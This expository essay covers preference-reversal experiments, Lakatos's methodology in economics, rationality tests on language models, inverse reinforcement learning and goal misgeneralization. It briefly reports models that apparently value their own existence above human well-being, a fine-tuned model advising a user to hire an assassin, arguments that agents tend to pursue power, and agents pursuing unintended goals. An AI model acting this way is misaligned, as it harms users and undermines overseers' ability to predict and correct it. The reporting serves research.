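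Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested whether people's choices between bets agreed with the prices they put on them, using 261 male undergraduates in three experiments. Each pair of bets contained a "P bet", with a high probability of winning, and a "$ bet", with a larger prize. The students first chose from each pair and later priced every bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students, or 73 per cent, put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair in which they had chosen the P bet.

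An interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded with one student gives the figures for a single pair, which he saw three times.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose B over A all three times. If his bids equal what each bet was worth to him, and he prefers more points to fewer, then even his lowest bid for A implies u(A) ≥ u(500) > u(400) = u(B). His choices require u(B) > u(A), and no utility function can satisfy both inequalities.

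Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downwards, whereas a choice has no natural starting point. The large prize therefore has more influence on prices than on choices. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that they found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lose money on average.

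The economists David Grether and Charles Plott did not believe the psychologists' finding. According to the abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They systematically examined the auxiliary hypotheses in the protective belt. The students might have been careless because nothing was at stake, or might have asked for more than a bet was worth because sellers usually do. They even considered that the students might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists.

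To deal with carelessness, they paid one group according to a decision drawn at random. To deal with bargaining, they asked the student to name the lowest price she would accept for a bet, and the experimenter then drew an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offer. Otherwise she plays the bet. If a bet is worth £4 to her but she asks for £5.50, an offer of £5 means she misses a sale she would have liked, so exaggerating can only hurt her.

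Students who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet 56 per cent of the time without incentives and 70 per cent of the time with them. The opposite reversal followed just over a tenth of $ bet choices in both groups, so carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation. Grether and Plott wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggest that no optimization principle lies behind even the simplest human choices. This evidence is strong because the experimenters had hoped for the opposite result.

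Economists then changed several different assumptions:

- In 1983 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden gave up transitivity. They proposed that people anticipate regret, so that the appeal of a bet depends on what they would be turning down to get it. This implied that people should also choose in circles when nobody asks them for a price, and more often in one direction than the other. In 1991 Loomes, Sugden and Chris Starmer reported such circles.
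- Charles Holt in 1986, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in 1987, kept the single ranking and gave up part of expected utility theory. They pointed out that Grether and Plott's payment procedures reveal true values only if that part holds. If this explained the reversals, a payment rule without the flaw should remove them.
- James Cox and Grether in 1996 had people price bets in repeated auctions, on the idea that a market teaches them to correct mistakes. As Collins and James (2015) note, this did reduce the incidence of reversals.

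Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested the first two proposals in 1990. Their payment rule used prices only to decide which of two bets a person would play, and the reversals continued, which is strong evidence against the second proposal. They also offered a sure sum between the two prices, perhaps 475 points for the student in the interview. If he takes 475 points rather than bet A, which he priced at 500 or more, he has overpriced A. If he prefers A to 475 points and 475 points to B, his choices are circular, because he also prefers B to A. Overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals they analysed, and circular choices for about a tenth.

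By Lakatos's standard, the economists' record is mixed, though better than the word "tautology" would suggest. Their repairs made new predictions, one of which failed, and they learned something from each. But the psychologists made the original discovery, predicting preference reversals before anyone had looked for them, and their explanation held up best in the 1990 test. Collins and James later explained reversals by combining the effect of how a question is asked with some randomness in choice.

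An economist could still save the single ranking by treating "bet A when priced" and "bet A when chosen" as different options. But this is informative only if one also predicts which way the answer will shift when the question changes, and the psychologists had already predicted that.

### The loss of confidence in Lakatos

Whether regret theory advanced the maximization programme or abandoned it depends on what the hard core contains. Weintraub's list includes agents having preferences and optimizing, but not transitivity, so his followers might count regret theory as a change to the protective belt. If the core instead contains the exact form of the postulate, which requires one transitive ranking, Loomes and Sugden gave it up. Becker included stable preferences in the heart of his approach, but Ostapiuk moves them outside the core, while allowing that his own list is open to discussion.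 If historians can redraw the core, they can also decide whether a given change preserves the programme or abandons it.

Novel facts caused more trouble. Lakatos used the term in several senses, including a fact that nobody knew and a known fact that the theorist had not used in building the theory. In an essay that Hausman reprints, Hands reports that historians who kept to Lakatos's definitions seldom found novel facts in economics, even in what the profession regards as its major advances. Economists often value a theory because it explains familiar facts with fewer assumptions, but this counts for little under Lakatos's method.

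Keynes's *General Theory* became a test case because it transformed economics but seems to have predicted few novel facts. Lakatos held that historians should reject an account of scientific method if it conflicts with what leading scientists recognize as their best work. If economists are right to count the *General Theory* among theirs, that rule counts against Lakatos's own account. Blaug argued that Keynes had in fact predicted novel facts. This defence is risky because historians may be tempted to stretch the definition of a novel fact until every admired theory passes.

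Hands, in *The Methodology of Economic Research Programmes*, made a different criticism of the 1976 volume. Most of its contributors wrote as if theories are tested against hard facts, whereas Popper and Lakatos both held that scientists have to decide which reports of observations to accept. The reversals depend on whether scientists decide to accept a stated price as a record of what somebody prefers.

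In 1989 Latsis sponsored a second conference, on Capri, where economists and philosophers reviewed fifteen years of this work. Mäki, who attended, remembers the atmosphere as that of "a happy funeral". Most contributors to the resulting volume, edited by de Marchi and Blaug in 1991, were critical of the method, and few philosophers of economics have since used it to judge whole programmes. Hands thinks it is still useful for more modest tasks, such as describing how a line of research developed or comparing two theories of the firm. A historian can also ask what a particular repair predicted without first deciding what belongs to the core. Holt, Karni and Safra's prediction failed, for example, and that counts against their repair whichever propositions one places in the core.

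## Choice experiments on language models

Since 2023, researchers have given language models many of the tests that economists designed for people. Researchers had to recruit more students to test each new explanation of preference reversals, but they can put the same question to a model thousands of times in an afternoon. Some models score better than people, but the scores depend heavily on how the researchers word the questions and on which answers they treat as coming from a single agent.

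### GPT-3.5 and the budget tasks

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They told it to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. In each of 25 tasks, it divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. The experiment had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times and conducted a parallel experiment with 347 Americans.

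| Average CCEI | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, original wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

In the original wording, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each version satisfied GARP perfectly, while 99.9 per cent of simulated random buyers violated it. The test therefore detects random choice well, but it cannot detect some very simple rules. A buyer who always spends 50 points on each good passes every time, because she acts as if she maximized the product of the two quantities. GPT-3.5 seems to have done more than split its points equally. The utility function that Chen and colleagues fitted to its food choices implies spending only about a third of the points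 on meat when meat costs twice as much as tomatoes.

Chen and colleagues then stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point. "One point buys two units" and "one unit costs half a point" describe the same budget, but the model's scores dropped in all four versions. They also dropped when the model had to pick from eleven listed combinations. People's scores tended to fall too, but by less.

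All 25 tasks behind each score used the same wording, so an economist cannot save the postulate by letting the model's ranking depend on the wording, the way the shopper's ranking of drinks depended on the day. GPT-3.5's choices under the new wording contradicted one another more often than its choices under the old wording did.

### Assigned professions

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, repeated the budget tasks with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and gave it a profession in its standing instructions. The average CCEI was 0.916 with no profession, 0.298 as an economist and 0.127 as a biotechnology expert. Wen attributes the lower scores to specialists following the rules of their field and neglecting general trade-offs.

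That explanation does not fit such low scores. An expert who always bought the product she considered safer, whatever it cost, would have a perfect CCEI. Harbaugh and colleagues' simulated choosers picked at random and still averaged 0.65 on their budgets, so an average of 0.127 suggests some other problem, such as unspent points or misread answers. Wen also counted more GARP violations for the agent with no profession (99) than for the biotechnology expert (88). He listed GPT's score in the 2023 experiment as 0.873, although Chen and colleagues reported averages above 0.99. Wen's study is therefore weak evidence about how much a profession matters. Chen and colleagues found that describing the decision maker as a child, an elderly person or a college graduate did not significantly change GPT-3.5's scores.

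### Rankings of five hundred outcomes

Budget tasks cover only a few goods. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes that ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability.

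They then fitted a utility function with some randomness in it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model picks x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If tea has an average utility of 1, coffee has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick tea 84 per cent of the time. The closer the fitted probabilities come to the observed ones, the more coherent the preferences.

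The choices of more capable models fitted better and formed cycles less often. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if each choice were a coin toss.

Combining the answers from the two orders assumes that the options are the outcomes, not the labels "A" and "B". A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so it counts as indifferent between all of them, even though each answer was decisive. The answers are also mainly stated preferences, since a model generally doesn't receive the outcome it picks, whereas the children in the GARP experiment got their potato chips.

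Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then asked models to choose between every version and 30 unrelated statements, repeating each question 20 times. A model that prefers version five to version four should choose version five at least as often as version four when each is compared with the same statement. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons in which a model kept all seven versions in order.

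| Model | Picks the better of two versions | Keeps all seven in order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% |

As the middle column shows, GPT-5.4 agreed with the intended ranking of the seven versions almost every time it compared two of them directly. This rules out the defence that it ranks them in some unusual way. The average in the last column across all 16 model settings was 59.5 per cent.

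However, the measure is strict. A single answer out of 140 can spoil the order, and Ajayi and colleagues found that a version's place in the ranking helped predict choices they had held back. The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. A small amount of randomness would show up mainly in close calls, such as those between neighbouring versions of one outcome, while randomly sampled outcomes usually differ a lot. But Ajayi and colleagues report that models mostly chose the same way nearly every time, which suggests that randomness is not the whole explanation.

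Their results also count against the claim that coherence grows with size. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but it had also written the test, which may have helped it.

### Gambles and spending by newer models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory, which is the version of the postulate for risky choices. Completeness and transitivity require a ranking of all gambles. Continuity requires that some mixture of a better and a worse outcome be as good as one in between. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble into two others not reverse the choice between them. Models that reason before answering satisfied these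 axioms more often than models that do not.

The continuity and independence tests are weak evidence of a model's own preferences, because the prompts told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model following that instruction passes if it calculates averages correctly, whatever it would otherwise prefer. Tak and colleagues also tested gambles without stating a goal, which gives better evidence. With reasoning on, the small open model Qwen3-4B still switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff began to exceed the sum.

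Newer commercial models do much the same. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports how often each model took a gamble over a sure option. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes these results:

| Model | Gamble worth more on average | Worth less | Worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
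| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini, an older model | 83% | 54% | 57% |

These figures measure how closely the models maximize average money, which is only one of the utility functions the theory allows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down a sixth of the favourable gambles, but a consistent, risk-averse agent would also turn some down. GPT-4o mini's choices are harder to defend, since it took more than half of the gambles worth less than the sure option.

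*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) records what agents do with a budget instead of what they say they prefer. GPT-5.4 worked on 115 questions that called for an expensive research step. Reaching that step cost about 322 units. The model never took it with a budget of 202, took it on one question with a budget of 370, and took it on three with a budget of 644. On easier questions, a Gemini agent with a large budget bought the same step 19 per cent of the time, although cheaper evidence was enough.

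Both agents wasted opportunities by their designers' standards, but neither result refutes the postulate. An agent that cares little about answering correctly, or a lot about saving units, could still be choosing what it ranks highest. As with GARP, the researcher has to assume something about what the agent wants more of before its use of units can count as evidence against the postulate.

### Scoring and training on the axioms

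According to Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), others can exploit language models' circular preferences with money pumps, and their inconsistent probabilities with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose the model money whatever happens. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 50 per cent. If it will buy bets at those prices, a trader can sell it a £1 bet on rain for 60p and a £1 bet on no rain for 50p. The trader collects £1.10 and pays out £1 whether or not it rains.

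Andrews proposes using such failures to score models and, optionally, to train them. A developer generates choice problems, collects the model's answers, and calculates a penalty that is zero when the answers are consistent. For budget tasks, the penalty could be 1 − CCEI. In the rain example, it would be the trader's sure profit per pound of stakes, £0.10 ÷ £2 = 0.05. Nobody has to label the right answers, so the developer can generate any number of problems. Andrews also suggests having a second model look for problems that the first is likely to fail.

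Aguiar and Kashaev warn that the penalty could disturb training in unexpected ways, that someone must choose its weight, and that the CCEI is very sensitive to how researchers design the test.

Andrews himself stresses the more basic limit that coherence does not restrict an agent's objective. A purchasing agent that always spent its user's money on whatever the user liked least would satisfy GARP. Mazeika and colleagues thought some of the coherent models they tested valued their own existence above human well-being. Removing every inconsistency from such a model would make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

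Training a model on an axiom also makes a pass weaker evidence. If a model has never seen budget tasks, a pass is some evidence that one ranking lies behind its choices. After training on the penalty, one would expect the model to pass similar tasks whether it has acquired a general ranking or only learned a trick that works on them, such as spending half of every budget on each good in two-good tasks. Harbaugh and colleagues had a similar problem with the economists who passed their test to avoid embarrassment. Even models not trained on GARP may have an advantage, since their training text includes economics textbooks, as Hadfield and Koh point out.

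A more informative test would use choices unlike those in training. A developer who has trained a model on grocery budgets could check whether it is also consistent when it allocates computing time or books travel, with no hint that anyone is testing it. The model might fail this test, so the postulate would still rule out some possible behavior.

Hutchison's chemists could protect their law about gases only by changing what they called a gas. AI developers can also retrain a model that violates the postulate until it complies, which makes the postulate true of the new model without redefining any terms. But the postulate is then partly a specification that developers have imposed, and its truth for that model is little evidence of how agents behave when nobody has trained them to satisfy it.

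### Who is choosing

Two choices can conflict only if the same agent made both. A shopper has one body and one budget, but a language model's weights (the numbers set in training) can run thousands of conversations at once under different instructions. The agent could be the weights, the persona the instructions describe, or the single conversation.

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between tea and coffee, coffee and juice, and tea and juice. She asks each question twice, once with the model playing a nurse and once with it playing a banker, and starts a new conversation each time. The six answers can form 2⁶, or 64, different records. If we ignore ties, the number of records that fit the postulate depends on whether we treat the model or each role as the chooser.

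| Chooser | What has to fit a single ranking | Records allowed, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | All six answers | 6 |
| The persona | The nurse's three answers, and separately the banker's three | 36 |
| The conversation | One answer at a time | 64 |

Three drinks can be ranked in six ways, so the postulate allows six rankings if the weights are the chooser and 36 pairs of rankings if two personas are the choosers. If each conversation is a separate chooser, the postulate excludes nothing, because no conversation contains two answers that could conflict. The researcher could make it testable again by asking all three questions in one conversation, but the earlier answers would then be part of the model's input, and the later ones might be consistent with them only for that reason.

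Personas can change a model's choices a great deal. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act frightened, it almost never gambled, and when they told it to act angry, it often gambled even though the sure sum was worth more. No single ranking of gambles fits both patterns. A separate ranking for each emotion could explain the difference, but not why the model also became somewhat less consistent within each emotion as the researchers made the emotion stronger.

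Earlier exchanges may also affect a model's choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Kimi K2.5 took 10 per cent of the unfavourable gambles in the "single" condition and 26 per cent in the "memory" condition.

Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, because it is not clear that different roles should agree. This is reasonable as long as the researcher fixes the roles beforehand. Chambers and colleagues proved that a theory of several selves is refutable when the number of selves is fixed, and the same holds for personas. If the researcher can add a new persona to explain each surprising answer, the theory fits all 64 records and can't be refuted.

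The right choice also depends on why somebody is asking. A company that runs a purchasing assistant under one set of instructions mainly needs to know whether that persona is consistent, while a developer who releases the weights publicly needs to know how much choices vary between personas.

### Rewording, resetting and copying

Hutchison complained that economists relied on "other things equal" without listing the other things. An experimenter testing a language model can list most of them: the weights, the instructions, the earlier messages, the order and wording of the options, the tools available, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

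Suppose that a language model acting as a purchasing agent, like the grocer's customers, buys no more tea when the price falls from £4 to £3. An economist could explain the customers' behaviour by a change of tastes or the hope of a further cut. The experimenter can test these explanations on the model by running the same copy from the same point in the conversation and changing only the price. The weights are identical in both runs, so a change of tastes between them cannot be the explanation. She can repeat each run twenty times to see how much the answers vary when nothing changes. To test the second explanation, she can add a sentence to both versions saying that the price will stay where it is.

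In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) calls a similar advantage "simulator omnipotence". Researchers who train agents in simulations control the process that produces their data and can cheaply produce millions of runs. Econometricians mostly have to work with choices that people have already made, often without a record of the reasons.

Some of these experiments would be impossible with people. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) describes one in which researchers told models they were anything from "very bad at math" to "a mathematical genius", to see whether odd choices between gambles come from difficulty with arithmetic. Combining the personas with different gambles and five models produced 15,200 runs. Researchers cannot vary a person's mathematical ability this way. But the instruction may change more than mathematical ability,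 because a model playing someone who is bad at mathematics may also act timid or careless.

Experimenters also lack full control over which model they test, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore uses only models with stable version identifiers. Even an experimenter who controls every word still has to decide which changes of wording leave the options the same.

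Andrews thinks that if rewording the same formal problem makes a model's choices inconsistent, the violation should count. That seems right for changes to the order of the options or the units of the prices. It is less clear for a change from "£3 a packet" to "reduced from £4 to £3 a packet". The price is the same, but the second description also gives the past price and a clue to the tea's quality, so the two may not be the same option, much as the last apple on Sen's tray was a different option from the other apples.

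An experimenter can often settle such cases by giving both descriptions the same information. If the model then makes the same purchases under "£3 a packet, £4 last week" as under the second description, it was responding to the information, and otherwise to the wording.

### Apparently irrational AI

Hadfield and Koh give several reasons not to treat language models as textbook economic agents, but some of their evidence is already old. They cite a finding that the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33 per cent better than guessing on tests of economic reasoning, and newer models are far more capable. They expected this and warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

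Hadfield and Koh's other reasons do not depend on how well a model reasons. When many agents trade with one another, small departures from what economists expect can add up to large differences in prices and outcomes, and tests on one model at a time will not reveal this. Training can also have unintended effects. They mention a model that researchers had trained to write insecure computer code, which then advised a user with marital problems to hire an assassin, something researchers could not have predicted from a budget task.

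When a model behaves strangely, a researcher has to decide what kind of explanation to look for. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare this to the choice social scientists have long faced in studying other cultures, between calling an unfamiliar practice irrational and looking harder for the reasons behind it. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed. They think these approaches can also show when an explanation that does not appeal to reasons would be better.

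Two of the experiments show why one kind of explanation is not enough. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act angry and asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. It answered "Indifferent". Its written reasoning was that an angry person would find the money unimportant. The answer, which looks irrational on its own, therefore makes sense as an attempt to play a part, although it is a poor guess about angry people. The model's reasons explain its answer here, and this explanation predicts that it will choose the $30 without the instruction to act angry.

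GPT-3.5's trouble with reworded prices is different, because no sensible goal would make a buyer contradict herself more often when prices appear as points per unit. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text. "50-50 split" is common in writing about dividing things, so the model's choices moved towards the middle when the price format was unfamiliar. "All or nothing" is common where there are lists of options, so its choices moved towards the first or last option when it chose from a list. This explanation does not involve preferences, but it can be tested. If it is right, the errors will cluster at the middle in one format and at the ends in the other, and they will shrink if developers train the model on more examples of the unfamiliar format.

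## Inferring a trained agent's goals and predicting what it does next

Friedman would have judged a utility function for a trained agent by its predictions. Many functions can fit what an agent has already done but give different predictions about what it will do next. This matters because developers test an agent in one set of circumstances and then release it into others.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

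In reinforcement learning, a developer gives an agent numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more of them. The result is a policy, a rule for what the agent does in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher observes the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it, much as an economist fits a utility function to a shopper's purchases.

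Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally and worked out which reward functions its behavior would maximize. There are many such functions, always including one that is zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that all policies are optimal under the zero reward, since none earns more than any other. The zero reward is the counterpart of the constant utility function that rationalizes any record of purchases.

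Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. Suppose a cleaning robot always goes to the kitchen rather than the hall, and rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Their rule assigns 1 to the kitchen and 0 to the hall, but 0.6 and 0.5 would explain the same behaviour. The two pairs of rewards lead to different predictions once the kitchen becomes harder to reach. If the battery power used to get there reduces the reward by 0.3, a robot with rewards of 1 and 0 still goes to the kitchen, while a robot with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 switches to the hall.

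Watching the agent in more settings can narrow down its possible goals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose randomly but take better options more often. How often such an agent takes each option shows how much better one is than another. In a common model, an agent takes tea over coffee with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference in reward, so 73 per cent tea implies d = 1 and 90 per cent implies d = 2.2. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in sufficiently different environments reveals the reward function up to a constant.

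Their proof requires the researcher to know the rule by which the agent turns rewards into choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far an agent can depart from the assumed rule before the inferred reward becomes wrong. It describes the rule that humans actually follow as practically impossible to capture in a simple model.

### What an agent wants and how well it plans

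Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without assuming any such rule. They divided an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. Here are two explanations of an agent that always takes tea over coffee:

- Tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and the planner picks the highest reward.
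- Tea is worth −1 and coffee 0, and the planner picks the lowest reward.

Watching the agent in more shops would not distinguish the two explanations, because it takes tea under both. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. For example, the planner can ignore the reward and always take tea.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the agent's goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length, so the two explanations of the tea-taking agent are about equally simple. A planner that ignores its reward is simpler than a realistic account of a person's goals and biases. They acknowledged that program length depends on the programming language,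 and that somebody could invent a language in which the realistic account is shortest, but they argued that this would not happen in a reasonable language.

Their result limits explanation more than prediction, because they assumed that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and all the explanations agree about that. The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to give the agent what it wants, or who changes part of the agent. For example, if a developer replaces the planner with one that reliably picks the highest reward, an agent that values tea will continue to take it, while an agent that dislikes tea will switch to coffee.

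The maximization postulate avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the planner picks the action with the highest reward. This is a reasonable starting point for a trained agent, because nobody has a reason to expect training to reverse both the goal and the planner, which would produce the same behaviour. But this argument relies on how training works, not on what the agent does, so it supports Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that the observer needs assumptions that behaviour cannot supply.

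### A medical agent with two possible models of the world

An observer who knows that an agent maximizes, and knows what it maximizes, may still be unable to predict it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, made four generous assumptions:

- The agent has a model of what causes what.
- It chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
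- Its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, a condition they call grounding.
- The observer can see how much utility each action produced.

In their simplest example, a medical agent chooses between treatments A and B to maximize the share of patients who recover. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see a patient's type. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1. After training, the agent has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at level 1. The table shows two models of the world that the agent might have learned.

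| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers in training (A / B) | Recovers at level 1, model 1 (A / B) | Recovers at level 1, model 2 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share recovering | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

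Both models fit the training data perfectly. They also make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. Their predictions can differ for the other three types because nobody has seen those patients at level 1. An agent with model 1 will choose B for the new patients, and an agent with model 2 will choose A, although both have the same goal and behaved identically in training.

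Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. If the agent knows nothing else about a patient, the observer can rule out A only if

P(level 1 and recovers on B) > P(level 1 and recovers on A) + P(level 0).

The left side is the worst case for B, in which none of the patients who were at level 0 would recover on it. The right side is the best case for A, in which all of them would recover on A. In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6, so A remains possible. With the treatments swapped, 0.2 is less than 0.4 + 0.6, so B remains possible too.

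Now suppose that 90 per cent of the training patients had been at level 1, and that 80 per cent of all patients were at level 1 and recovered on B, compared with 30 per cent on A. Since 0.8 is more than 0.3 plus the 0.1 of patients who were not at level 1, the observer could be certain the agent would not choose A. Under these assumptions, an agent is predictable to the extent that its training covered the new circumstances. Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer can never rule out any decision if the agent learns that something about the patients has changed but not how.

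*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects that this analysis takes the agent's utility function as given, though training may have produced a different goal. Suppose developers train an agent to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent may learn to identify correct code, or to predict what a human engineer would call correct. These two goals lead to different judgments when somebody writes code to fool the engineer.

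The objection to the main theorem is fair, but Bellot and colleagues also considered agents that pursue a substitute for the recorded goal. They found that an observer who knows nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the recorded one can infer nothing about its choices in new settings. Assuming that the two goals usually agree makes some inference possible, but with wider bounds than in the main theorem.

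A few predictions require no knowledge of the agent's goal. Suppose one door leads to outcome x and a second leads to a choice between y and z. If every ranking of the three is equally likely, an agent that always pursues its top-ranked outcome will take the second door two times in three. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, generalized this idea to argue that power is useful for most goals. But he also proved that no such tendency can rank all the options an agent might face. He expects the tendency to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

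### The coin at the end of the level

A goal that fits perfectly in training can fail afterwards, as an experiment with the simple video game CoinRun shows. In each level, a character starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Only the coin earned a reward, of 10, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" explained the training equally well.

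When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. Someone who inferred from the training record that the agents' goal was to get the coin would have predicted their behavior correctly until the coin was moved.

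A simple success rate can hide the failure, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, rather than partial learning of the intended goal.

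The agent might have been trying to "get to the end" or to reach the tall wall there, so Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments. These favoured "move right" as the better description. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

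A little variety in training can greatly reduce the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels made the CoinRun agents much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Bellot and colleagues' theorem covers the worst case, in which an agent may have learned anything consistent with its training. Real networks seem to generalize less arbitrarily, so experiments may reveal patterns that the theorem cannot guarantee.

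### Training rewards and learned goals

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such patterns in agents that move through mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes. Twelve agents learned one goal, such as reaching a red cross, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

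For each agent, they fitted a score to every object using three-quarters of the pairs. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Nothing in the training required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, so this is good evidence that a fitted utility function can predict new choices. It is weaker evidence that the function would predict choices in a different setting, because the pairs used for fitting and testing came from the same kind of maze.

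The most recent training reward was a poorer guide. Agents still valued features of an earlier goal after training on a new one, and a feature shared by both goals gained more value, so the new goal's other feature gained less. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows why. In this version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Every colour and shape starts at 0, and training raises the goal's value to 2 by adding equally to its two features.

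| After training on | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red crosses, then red rings | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red rings only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When training on rings begins, redness already supplies half of the required value, so the ring shape gains only 0.5. Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent should then take the cross about 62 per cent of the time, even though its last reward was for rings. An agent trained only on red rings should take the ring about 73 per cent of the time.

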